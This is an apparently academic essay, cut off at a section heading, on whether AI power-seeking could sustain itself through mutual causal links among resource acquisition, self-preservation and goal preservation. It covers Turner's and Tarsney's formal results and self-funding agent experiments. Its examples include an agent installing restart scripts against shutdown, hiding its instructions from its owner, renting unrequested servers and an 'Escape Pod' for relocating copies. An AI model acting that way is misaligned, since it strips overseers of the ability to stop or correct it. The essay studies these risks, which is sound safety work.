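# Mutual support among instrumental subgoals: could power-seeking in AI persist without a single goal behind it?

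## The three subgoals and two ways to explain why they occur together

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems with very different purposes will tend to adopt many of the same means, because some means are useful for almost any purpose. Money, computing power and continued operation help a system that plays chess as well as one that books flights. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI rely on the thesis a good deal, since it offers a reason to expect dangerous behaviour even from a system whose job looks harmless.

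A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental subgoal is one it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. The best-known instrumental subgoals are resource acquisition, self-preservation and goal preservation. Suppose a small shop hands its advertising to an AI agent, a program in which a language model acts on its own through software tools. The agent rents more server time than the owner asked for (resource acquisition). It installs a script that restarts it whenever someone stops it (self-preservation). It also saves its current instructions where the owner's later edits won't reach them (goal preservation). None of this takes unusual ability, and each step could plausibly help the shop sell more.

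### Drives and reasons

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, illustrates the three subgoals with a chess robot. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own standards it should give a very low rating to any action that allows this. If someone rewrites its utility function (the numerical ranking of outcomes that encodes its goals), it will maximise something other than chess. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost every goal, including chess.

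He allowed some odd exceptions to goal preservation. A utility function might reward its own alteration. It might take up so much storage that the agent benefits from deleting part of it. Or an agent might deter its enemies by adding a taste for revenge to its utility function, even when revenge harms the agent, and letting them see the change.

Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue such values. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with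 nearly anything else they care about.

In Bostrom's version, an agent has reasons to pursue the subgoals, but it has to recognise those reasons, which he thinks is more likely the more intelligent it is. The drawbacks of acting on them can also outweigh them, so an agent with no easy way to gather resources may do better not to try. His argument for goal preservation covers only final goals, and he expects an intelligent agent to change its *subgoals* routinely as it learns more. If that is right, a rational agent should drop a subgoal that no longer serves its final goal. For example, it should stop collecting resources once extra ones stop helping.

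The thesis's predictive value is disputed. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reviews the formal "power-seeking theorems" and their recent critics. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive use, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its final goals. He also observes that many if not all of the proposed convergent goals can be described as seeking power. Self-preservation fits this description because an agent must survive to have any power, and resource acquisition fits because resources increase what an agent can do. Goal preservation fits less well, since an agent whose goals have changed may have as much power as before and use it for something else. With that reservation, "power-seeking cluster" is an adequate name for resource acquisition, self-preservation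 and goal preservation occurring together in one system.

### Common causes and networks

When several things regularly turn up together, there may be one hidden cause that produces them all. Or they may cause one another.

Suppose someone sleeps badly, feels tired all day and worries a great deal. A doctor who regards depression as an underlying disease will think it causes all three symptoms, much as a heart attack causes chest pain. But the symptoms could also sustain each other without such a disease. Bad nights cause fatigue, fatigue ruins concentration, poor concentration gives the person something to worry about, and the worry causes another bad night. The philosopher Hane Htut Maung discusses almost exactly this loop in *Diagnosis and causal explanation in psychiatry* (2016). It comes from the network approach, which Borsboom developed into a theory in *A network theory of mental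 disorders* (2017). Maung argues that such links can explain why symptoms form a stable cluster even when patients have quite different underlying problems.

The two explanations imply different results from treatment. If one disease causes all the complaints, a pill that only improves sleep should leave the worry unchanged, apart from any comfort a good night's sleep brings. If the complaints cause one another, better sleep should reduce the fatigue and then the worry. Maung notes that the network approach fits therapies that often relieve some symptoms by treating others. Both explanations can also be true of the same patient, since an illness might start all the complaints and the loop might then maintain them. *Perceived Causal Networks*, a study of how therapists and patients judge such diagrams, mentions feedback loops as a possible reason why depression lasts.

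The danger is that stories about loops are easy to tell, whether or not they are true. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, a critical assessment, points out that network theorists justify the arrows between symptoms by saying that they make sense, and that intuition may be a poor guide to causes. Some arrows don't even make intuitive sense. Maung notes that it is not obvious why hallucinations should cause blunted emotion in schizophrenia, or how mania and depression could cause each other in bipolar disorder. In those cases, he thinks one has to appeal to something underlying the symptoms. The same caution applies to software. Money *could* help a program stay running, but we would have to check whether it does in a given system, and do the same for every other link in the loop.

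### Two meanings of "supports"

"Resource acquisition supports self-preservation" is ambiguous, and a lot depends on which meaning one has in mind.

Saying that one subgoal supports another can mean that a planner pursuing the first has a reason to pursue the second. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) puts each drive in this form. For example, an agent that wants to excel at chess, and would win more often with extra resources, should try to acquire them. Each of these sentences starts with a goal, and without that goal the "should" has no basis.

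It can also mean that having one makes the other more likely, whether or not anyone planned it. A definition from the network literature is useful here. According to *Network-based methods for psychometric data of eating disorders*, the relation between two symptoms is causal if some possible intervention on one of them changes the probability distribution of the other. In standard notation, A is a cause of B if

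P(B | do(A = a)) ≠ P(B | do(A = a′))

for some pair of values a and a′, where "do" means that somebody or something sets A from outside, as opposed to merely observing it. No goal appears anywhere in the definition.

Suppose the shop's agent runs on a server that draws its fees from a prepaid account. Top up the account and the agent is more likely to be running next month; drain it and the agent is less likely to be. This holds if the agent paid the money in as part of a plan to survive, and it holds equally if the owner did, or if the money arrived through a billing error. The balance is a cause of continued operation regardless of anyone's reasons. (Whether a healthy balance also makes the agent readier to go after more money is another matter, and a harder one.)

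One subgoal can also give a planner a reason to pursue another without itself bringing the other about. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later paper on Omohundro's site, considers a system that exists in many copies, so that losing any one of them is less of a catastrophe. It argues that a copy will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is surer of its own commitment to the utility function than of the other copies'. That gives a planner a reason to keep this particular copy running. But the copy's steady goals improve its chances of survival only if a planner acts on that reason or someone outside prefers to keep a predictable system in service.

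The two meanings are easy to confuse because good instrumental reasons usually depend on causal facts. When Bostrom writes that a superintelligence could use extra physical resources to build backup systems or perimeter defences, he gives it a reason to acquire those resources. The reason is good only because backups make survival more likely, which would still be true if the superintelligence lost its goal. Omohundro extends his drives to companies, insect hives and bacteria, which he counts as systems trying to accomplish something. A bacterium presumably doesn't recognise reasons, so if it behaves as though it should protect itself, selection has produced the behaviour that planning produces in the chess robot.

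Only the causal meaning of support helps answer whether a power-seeking cluster could exist without a goal behind it. If subgoals supported each other only by giving a planner reasons to pursue them, removing the goal would also remove the support. Causal links might survive, but something would still have to operate them. For example, prepaid billing turns money into server time automatically, but someone or something has to order a backup. In a system without a planner at the top, that would have to be a script, a habit left over from training, or people outside the system who see a benefit in doing it.

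### What the cluster would have to survive

The question, then, is whether causal links among resource acquisition, self-preservation and goal preservation could hold the cluster together in an AI system that has no unified goal. "No unified goal" means that no single final goal, and no consistent ranking of several, recommends all three. Such a system can still pursue things. It might chase whatever the latest instruction mentions, or have aims that conflict and take turns. ("Subgoal" becomes a slightly loose word in this setting, since there may be no goal for it to be under.)

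Anyone who claims that the subgoals hold together also needs to say what changes they hold together through. The obvious candidates are a change of instruction, retraining and the loss of the original task. For each of these, it takes some care to pick an example that would distinguish the explanations.

If the owner reassigns the agent from advertising to bookkeeping and it keeps its spare server time and restart script, that shows very little. Both are about as useful for bookkeeping as they were for advertising, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. It would be stronger evidence if the owner asked for one last report and then a permanent stop, and the agent still kept them.

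When developers retrain a model, they adjust its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Bostrom expects an agent with a single final goal to resist this, because it has a reason to protect that goal. He would find it harder to explain a cluster of subgoals that came back after retraining had removed the goal, if anyone could establish that it had been removed.

An agent that goes on collecting resources after the shop closes, when there is nothing left to advertise, could still be pursuing a single goal. Bostrom gives a similar example in a footnote, where an agent's only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32 and that they meet the specification, so long as checking had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility. Stronger evidence for mutual support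 would be a cluster of subgoals that persists when no remaining goal gives the agent a reason to pursue them, and that weakens when someone removes the links between them.

There are three rival accounts of why the cluster might occur:

- On the single-goal account, it occurs because one final goal recommends each of its members.
- On the mutual-support account, the members keep one another going through causal links, and no unified goal is needed.
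- On the separate-behaviours account, the system learned each behaviour on its own, or something triggers each on its own, so that no drive joins them.

The single-goal account is a common-cause explanation, in which the final goal corresponds to the disease. The mutual-support account is a network explanation. Both could apply to a real system if, for example, one goal started the cluster and causal links between the subgoals then maintained it.

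The single-goal account comes from Omohundro and Bostrom. Nobody appears to have set out the mutual-support account in full for AI systems, so it has to be assembled from several literatures. Its form of explanation comes from psychiatry, where Borsboom and others devised it for symptoms. Some of the individual links between subgoals come from Omohundro and Bostrom, who offered them as reasons for an agent that already has a goal. Treating those links as causes, and asking whether they could form a loop, goes beyond what any of these writers claimed.

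## One goal behind all the subgoals

Suppose the shop's agent has a single final goal, to sell as much as possible over the next year, and can predict reasonably well what its actions will lead to. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot then applies to it too. The agent will forecast lower sales if the owner stops it in March or edits its instructions so that it maximises newsletter sign-ups instead, and higher sales if it rents more server time to test adverts. That one goal therefore gives it a reason to keep running, keep its instructions unchanged and acquire more server time.

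The agent needs no fear of death or love of money for this. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a superintelligence would want to survive even if it had no inborn instinct for self-preservation. The main attraction of the single-goal account is that it gets three behaviours out of one cause plus ordinary competence. Omohundro and Bostrom could use it to predict them long before anyone had a capable AI agent to observe. (The mutual-support account, by comparison, has to say how the loop got going.)

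An agent has reason to pursue subgoals such as survival only as long as its final goal needs them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) builds on Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead, adding that a robot whose only goal is to fetch a coffee has no use for survival once it has fetched it. Goals with a broad scope give an agent reasons to survive and gather resources on a much larger scale.

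### When the reasoning applies

Many systems don't reason like this. Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, lists the conditions an AI must meet for the usual account of power-seeking to apply to it. The first four concern agency. The system must be able to search over plans and choose among them by some criterion. Its behaviour in the case at hand must come from such planning, since a language model might be able to plan and still produce its output in some other way. It must be coherent enough over time to carry out the plan it chose, without dropping it for some other priority. And its search must include plans that involve seeking power, because an agent can overlook a plan it would have liked.

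For Carlsmith, only some part of the system's motivation has to concern outcomes in the world, with a time horizon long enough for the system to acquire power and then use it. A system with a coding task due in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, however much they would help. Carlsmith doesn't require a single final goal, so an agent with several aims could seek power for the sake of one of them.

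But its other aims then count too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. Suppose the shop's agent wants high sales and also wants to stop whenever the owner tells it to. When the owner says stop, survival serves the first aim but defeats the second, so predicting what the agent will do requires knowing how much weight it gives to each.

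Carlsmith deals with this by comparing whole options. He imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has roughly an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under another name. Power would be useful to her, but whether the theft makes sense depends much more on how much she wants the money on those terms, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad getting caught would be, and how happy she is in her job.

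He expects AI developers to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motivation more or less by default, because a system that can run a company or finish a week-long coding project has to make plans and stick to them. He is less sure that the incentives will favour seeking power. As he reads it, the classic argument was about a superintelligence that could take over the world so easily that it hardly had to consider failure.

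When an agent has many aims, the common cause in the single-goal account is the agent's overall ranking of outcomes, which must be fairly stable for the account to work. One plan can't explain why a system that abandons Monday's plan on Tuesday has server time, a restart script and saved instructions. If such a system still showed the whole cluster of subgoals, we would need one of the other accounts to explain it.

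### Counting the goals that favour staying on

"Almost any goal" suggests a count of goals, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides a way to count them. The paper uses Markov decision processes, which are simplified environments made up of states and the actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, usually with later rewards discounted.

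In a very small example, an agent can either shut down or continue. If it shuts down, it stays in the state Off. If it continues, it can then move to A, B or C and stay there. The agent is patient, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the values 10, 6, 3 and 1, one to each final state, and each assignment is a different goal.

| Value of Off | Number of arrangements | Best value available by continuing | Better choice |
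| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Shut down |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | Continue |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | Continue |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | Continue |

Continuing is the better choice for 18 of the 24 goals. Averaged over all 24, shutting down is worth (10 + 6 + 3 + 1)/4 = 5, and continuing is worth (6 + 10 + 10 + 10)/4 = 9.

Those averages are, in essence, what Turner and colleagues mean by power. For each reward function, they ask how well an agent could do from a given state if it acted optimally, and they average the answer over many reward functions. A state from which one could do well by many different standards is a powerful one. In full, the power of a state s at discount rate γ is

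POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R is the reward function, V\* is the value of acting optimally from s under R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that part of its reward. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state with two lasting options has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three options, as in the small tree, the figure is 3/4.

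The count of 18 to 6 doesn't depend on the particular values. If a goal gives Off the highest value, swapping Off's value with A's produces a goal that favours continuing. Each goal that favours shutdown has a partner of this kind, and no two share the same one. The goals that favour shutdown therefore can't outnumber those that favour continuing, which also include the goals that put B or C on top. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Under certain conditions on the environment, if one branch offers a copy of everything the other offers, plus something more, then for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger branch as the smaller one.

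Shutdown is usually a dead end, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. They keep the rules of movement, discard the score, and look at a position where going left gets the player killed by a ghost. Most reward functions make it better not to go left, because the player can reach far more states by staying alive. This is true even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring.

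This is good support for the link between having a goal and self-preservation, at least for optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they acknowledge that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. The support for the rest of the cluster is weaker. They extrapolate from their results to conjecture that agents will accumulate resources. They don't address goal preservation, because the reward function is fixed and the agent never has to decide whether to let anyone change it.

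A count of goals also doesn't show how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and a careful designer might pick one of the six that favour shutdown. The more powerful position doesn't always suit most goals, either. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with 2/3. Seeking power there is a bit like driving out to a big motorway junction when a smaller road already goes to most of the places one might want to visit. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that an agent could value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

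### Power as a choice of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that assumed less about the agent's goals and environment. He uses decision trees in which each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. In his simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and at least one more.

A dead agent has only one lottery, the one that results from its never acting again. A living agent can get roughly the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, and it has other strategies as well. An agent with a randomly generated utility function is therefore more likely to choose survival than death, though it won't always do so.

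The argument for resources is stronger but relies on more idealisation. Extra money or computing power may improve an agent's chances whatever it is trying to do, so that the set of lotteries available to it grows in every direction. When that happens, practically every agent that cares about outcomes at all will choose the extra resources and accept at least a small risk of something bad to get them. Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit this pattern, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others.

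Those messier cases make him doubt how much the thesis predicts. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three each have probability 1/3. In position Y, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three each have probability 1/6. An easily pleased agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 can expect 1 from X and 5/6 from Y, so it prefers X. A choosy agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 can expect 1/3 from X and 1/2 from Y, so it prefers Y. Tarsney uses an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of positions can predict agents' choices when we know nothing about their goals.

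Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents, unless they could already expect something very good without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. The thesis may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest have far less power than this and pursuing power is risky. The shop's agent lives in such a world. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney also leaves goal preservation out of the formal argument, by assuming that his agents are certain their utilities won't change.

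### Removing the goal and blocking a subgoal

On the single-goal account, an AI pursues self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal preservation only because each serves its final goal. If somebody removed the chess robot's interest in chess without replacing it, the robot would have no reason to avoid being switched off, look for more memory, or protect the rest of its programming. Some leftover behavior might persist for a while. For example, a restart script would keep working until it broke, but the robot would have no reason to repair it.

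Blocking a single subgoal should do much less. Suppose the owner caps the agent's spending so firmly that it gives up trying to get more. The agent still sells more when it is running, so it still has a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to object to the newsletter edit. Both reasons come directly from the goal.

A competent planner also pursues some subgoals for the sake of others. The agent might want part of its server time for backup copies of itself. If the owner credibly promised to keep it running until December, it would need the backups less and might give up the extra servers. If the owner instead set a shutdown date that nobody could move, the agent would lose interest in investments whose benefits would come after that date, and might become keener on those whose benefits would come before it. In both cases, a change in the agent's prospects for survival alters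 how much it wants resources, and both subgoals still serve a single goal.

So the single-goal account is consistent with one subgoal weakening when an experimenter blocks another. The test is whether the link between them depends on the goal. The agent wants money for backups because it wants backups for sales. On the single-goal account, if it lost its interest in sales and nothing replaced it, it should stop wanting both the backups and the money for them. On the mutual-support account, at least some of the links between subgoals would have to persist.

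### Where the subgoals come apart

All of this assumes that a typical goal gives an agent reason to pursue the whole cluster of subgoals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts this. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from everything she could want, and asks which choices those desires are likely to make rational. He finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, choices that give her more choices later, and keeping her desires as they are. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

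Part of the reason is that Sia can care about anything, including how she gets to an outcome and whether she is around to see it. If she has only two options and nothing to decide afterwards, her random desires are equally likely to favour either option, even if one is death.

In the small tree, Gallow's bias towards more choices leads to Turner and colleagues' result by another route: random desires would favour continuing, because the best of A, B and C will probably beat Off. But Gallow denies that the branch with more choices is always the one that keeps Sia alive. In his counterexample, she can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she plays and survives, she faces the same decision again. Suppose the game lasts at most five rounds. She then has six plans: take the safe option in one of the five rounds,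 or play roulette in all five. Five of the six plans begin with roulette. If she is equally likely to adopt any plan, as Gallow assumes, she will probably play roulette in the first round.

His case for desire preservation has a similar structure. Sia must choose between two prizes, and beforehand she can change her desires so that she will pick the first. If she keeps her present desires, she can choose the better of two possible futures, one for each prize. If she changes them, the only possible future is one in which she gets the first prize. If the values of these three futures are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping her desires turns out better two times out of three.

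Gallow's result is about agents changing their desires, so it doesn't automatically extend to survival. In an online discussion of the paper, he replied that an agent that dies hasn't retained its desires, but it hasn't changed them either. He also explained that by a "bias" he means only a probability above 1/N when there are N options, which can still be very low.

Gallow also objects to inferring that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful. He says that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Defenders of the thesis sometimes reply that acquiring things will cost a superintelligence much less. He answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is already making assumptions about its desires.

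Tarsney's argument about survival is the most direct reply. It depends on whether a living agent that does nothing gets the same outcome as a dead one. The two outcomes are close enough for an agent that cares about sales, but not for Sia, whose desires might distinguish a world in which she sits idle from one in which she no longer exists. It seems to me, then, that Gallow is right about desires drawn at random from everything conceivable, and Tarsney is closer to right about the sort of goals people give to software. The roulette game is also unusual because its safe option leaves the player alive with nothing further to decide. Ordinary survival usually brings further choices, as it would for the shop's agent if it were still running next week. Gallow could accept this, because he claims that everything depends on the decision the agent faces.

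Defenders of the single-goal account can answer this criticism, but they have to drop the claim that the subgoals always occur together. One goal in one environment might give a system reason to preserve its desires but no reason to pursue anything else on the list. An AI system that protected its goals but was indifferent to being switched off could therefore still have a unified goal. The account would have a harder time explaining why the three behaviours stayed together even in settings where the system's goal gave it no use for one of them.

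### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require desire preservation.

Suppose the chess robot lets someone change its goal to playing draughts. It stops playing chess, but it isn't failing by its own standards, because playing chess is no longer its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler conclude that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby neglect a required means to any goal it has. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is having good reasons for the ends themselves. Giving up chess might be a failure of ends-rationality, but the instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.

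The obvious reply is that the robot has to decide before the rewrite, when it still cares about chess and can foresee that the rewrite will lead to less of it. If having a goal involves a disposition to choose whatever one expects will achieve it, the robot will refuse, whether or not consenting would be irrational. In a LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one commenter suspected that the disagreement was about the word "goal". The commenter wrote that the systems to fear are those that want something the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder, and that it was unclear why the paper's argument would make any difference to them.

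I think the reply works for agents that judge the future by what they want now, such as Gallow's Sia and the chess robot as Omohundro describes it. But an AI system could competently pursue its current goal without caring whether it will have the same goal tomorrow. Such a system would have reasons to keep running and gather resources while the goal lasted, but no reason to preserve the goal. If its aims nevertheless stayed the same for years, something else would have to explain this, such as its training or an owner who preferred not to change them.

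## Subgoals that keep one another going

An AI system that was indifferent to its future goals might still keep the same goals for years if it had money for safe storage and nobody interrupted it. Its stable goals might then help it finish paid work, and the pay would keep it running. According to the mutual-support account, resources, continued operation and stable goals can sustain one another in this way more generally.

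Each of the three subgoals could support the other two, which makes six links. Some of the mechanisms come from Omohundro and others from recent work on agents that pay their own bills, but joining all six links into one loop is a reconstruction.

### Money and continued operation

Programs cost money to run. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, list the expenses of an agent that supports itself: calls to a language model, outside tools, rented servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. If the shop's agent controlled a wallet with enough in it, it could go on paying for these after the owner stopped. According to Bankless' *Web 4 cost of autonomy*, an open-source agent template called Automaton checks its wallet, spends less when the balance is low and stops when it reaches zero. But an agent may need something money can't buy. As Qu and colleagues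 point out, an agent that depends on a single hosting account goes down when somebody closes the account, however much money it has.

In the other direction, a program must be running to earn money. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade, sell analysis or launch digital tokens, then spend the income on the computing that keeps them running. The paper's term for this is "digital metabolism".

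This link fails when an agent costs more to run than it earns. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. None could keep running on its starting money and earnings alone, and the researchers eventually gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by an agent called sami. Early in the experiment, a timer woke sami every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep, so running more made it poorer.

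### Continued operation and preserved aims

A language-model agent's aims depend partly on its weights and partly on text it reads at the start of each session. While running, it can check that text, restore a damaged copy or undo somebody's edit. The model behind each OpenLife agent remembers nothing between sessions, so the agent starts from files in which it has described itself. It can pass on its aims through these files only if another session starts. After the trouble with the timer, sami rewrote one of its files as a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

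But an agent's aims can also survive in a file on disk while the program is off, and in some ways they are safer there. An essay on Redwood Research's blog, written with Westover and Khandelwal, describes a hypothetical research system whose long-term memory lets it learn for months at a time but also changes its dispositions. Sometimes the system thinks about moral philosophy and decides to revise its values. Running preserves an agent's aims only if the agent repairs them faster than experience alters them, or if somebody would have overwritten its files while it was off.

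Stable goals can help an agent stay in operation because others are more willing to support a system they recognise. The OpenLife agents designed a way to sign digital fingerprints of one another's memories, as evidence that each was still the same agent. They also designed an "Escape Pod" that could move an encrypted copy of an agent elsewhere if the group agreed that the agent's host machine had failed. An agent would presumably find it harder to get this kind of help if its peers no longer recognised it.

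Keeping its aims works against a system's survival when those aims make people want to stop it. If the shop's owner wants newsletter sign-ups and the agent keeps pushing sales, the owner has a reason to replace the agent. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, Omohundro suggests that a criminal AI system might agree to change its aims, adding law-abiding terms to its utility function to avoid imprisonment.

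### Money and preserved aims

An agent with money can buy spare copies of its instructions, software that detects errors in them, and security against intruders. It can also avoid having to sell its goals, unlike Omohundro's example of a system so poor that it accepts payment for modifying its goals to promote a marketer's products. This protection fails if the agent spends its money on changing itself, and a richer agent can afford more such changes. Qu and colleagues warn that agents can damage behaviour that used to work when they update their own memory, prompts or strategies.

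Steady aims can help an agent earn money because many paid jobs are long. An agent that forgets what the client wanted halfway through a job won't get paid, and Qu and colleagues count the difficulty of keeping the same intentions over many steps among the main obstacles to self-funding agents. But they also worry that an agent built for honest work could drift into spam or fraud if these reliably paid better. In such a market, the shop's agent would earn less by keeping its aims steady and sticking to honest adverts.

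The links between money and operation are the best supported, since anyone can check a bill or an invoice. The four links that involve aims are less certain, and some of them can reverse. The loop doesn't need all six links, because money could keep a system running, running could let it maintain its aims, and steady aims could bring in more money. But if no link to preserved aims held, the result would be a program that funded itself and kept running while its aims drifted, so it would have only two of the three subgoals.

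Qu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only agents with a fixed objective from a developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. These agents earn money, copy themselves and adapt their methods, and each activity helps the others, but they fit the single-goal account because their objective is fixed.

### Having money and looking for it

All six links concern states, meaning what a system has, whereas power-seeking is a tendency to try to get things. Suppose the owner adds money to the agent's account every month, the server restarts by itself after a crash, and the instructions sit in a file that nobody can edit. The agent has money, continued operation and stable aims, and these may well support one another, but it makes no effort to obtain any of them.

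A program can pay its own running costs without becoming more acquisitive. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that rents its own servers and makes copies of itself. A person starts the first copy, and after that only economic settings passed from each copy to the next control the network. The developers ran the code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the market for rented servers. More money lets such a program rent another server, but its readiness to do so comes from its code and settings, so a good year won't increase that readiness unless those change.

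The gap is easier to see in symbols. Let S be the system's states (its money, running copies and unchanged aims) and T its tendencies to get or keep them. From one month to the next,

S(next) = f(S, T)

T(next) = g(T, S)

In the first equation, what the system has next month depends on what it has now and what it tries to do. In the second, what it tries to do next month may depend on what it has now. If g ignores S, the tendencies stay where training or a programmer left them, however strongly the states support one another. The mutual-support account works only if g depends on S in such a way that having money, running for longer or keeping the same aims makes the system readier to seek these things, or at least stops its readiness from fading.

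Automaton's economising doesn't meet this requirement. The program behaves differently when its balance is low, but it follows a rule for what to do at each balance, and changes in the balance don't alter that rule.

### How success could change a tendency

Notes are the most obvious way for a state to affect a tendency. In OpenLife, one process turns an agent's recent activity into pairs of actions and outcomes, and a language model judges how well they went. Another process edits a policy file, keeping only changes that recur across several episodes. The agent reads that file when it next wakes. Suppose selling essays pays for extra sessions. The agent sells more essays in those sessions, the sales go into its records, and the policy file comes to include advice to sell them. Having money has then made the agent more inclined to seek it, although its weights haven't changed.

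Masumori and colleagues haven't yet measured whether this process works. Their experiment gives clearer evidence for a simpler claim, that text can change an agent's tendencies. The platform they started from included an instruction to its agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power-seeking. In late April, the researchers removed that instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply. They acknowledge that they can't separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new wording. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, the rise also doesn't show that an agent's successes can produce such text.

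The notes wouldn't have to mention power. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how harmless memories from earlier tasks can affect an agent's behaviour in later, unrelated ones. A note that an extra server fixed a delay in the advertising could lead the shop's agent to rent one for the bookkeeping too.

The same thing can happen within a session, because a language model responds to everything in its current input. The effect ends with the session unless the agent leaves something for others to read. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that an agent could pass on bad tendencies through a shared codebase, even by accident. It describes spread during deployment as the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers' intentions, but still quite unlikely,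 because these AIs are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

Developers could also close the loop unintentionally by retraining a model on its own records. If they kept only the sessions in which an agent finished its job, and agents with spare server time finished more often, sessions in which an agent rented extra servers would be overrepresented in the training data. The next version would then learn to rent more. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) treats changes to the model itself as one of four ways in which self-improving agents can go wrong, along with changes to their memory, tools and workflow. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* anticipates that future models may update their values and goals while in use, in which case such changes would not have to wait for a new version.

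Finally, a tendency can become more common in a population even if no single agent changes. Suppose 10 agents out of 100 are acquisitive. Each acquisitive agent, including each new copy, earns enough to copy itself once a month, while the other 90 just survive. After three months, there are 80 acquisitive agents and 90 others, so the acquisitive share has risen from 10% to 47%.

*A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes a similar setup in Spore.fun, an experiment in which AI agents compete by issuing digital tokens. An agent can have two "children" when its market valuation reaches a threshold. If the valuation falls too low, the agent dies and what is left in its wallet goes to its parent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* mentions a study of Spore.fun that found extinctions, agents exploiting quirks of the platform, and descendants that behaved differently from one another.

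Copying can also work together with note-taking. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* describes a thought experiment in which a successful agent creates others and gives them its written lessons. One descendant discovers that low bids win more jobs, and its own descendants inherit the strategy. Another bids for jobs that are too hard, runs out of money and dies.

These routes exist, but there is little sign yet that power-seeking has spread through them. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argued that selection among text memories should be weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning, in which developers adjust a model's weights to reward successful behaviour. If training hasn't produced power-seeking, the commenter reasoned, the much weaker selection among memories probably won't either. This argument is weaker if developers work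 hard to prevent power-seeking during training but ignore it after release. *Frontier labs need an antimemetics division* observes that language models have mostly not spread ideas of their own so far, apart from habits of grammar and vocabulary, but predicts that this will change as networks of agents become common.

### When the weights are frozen

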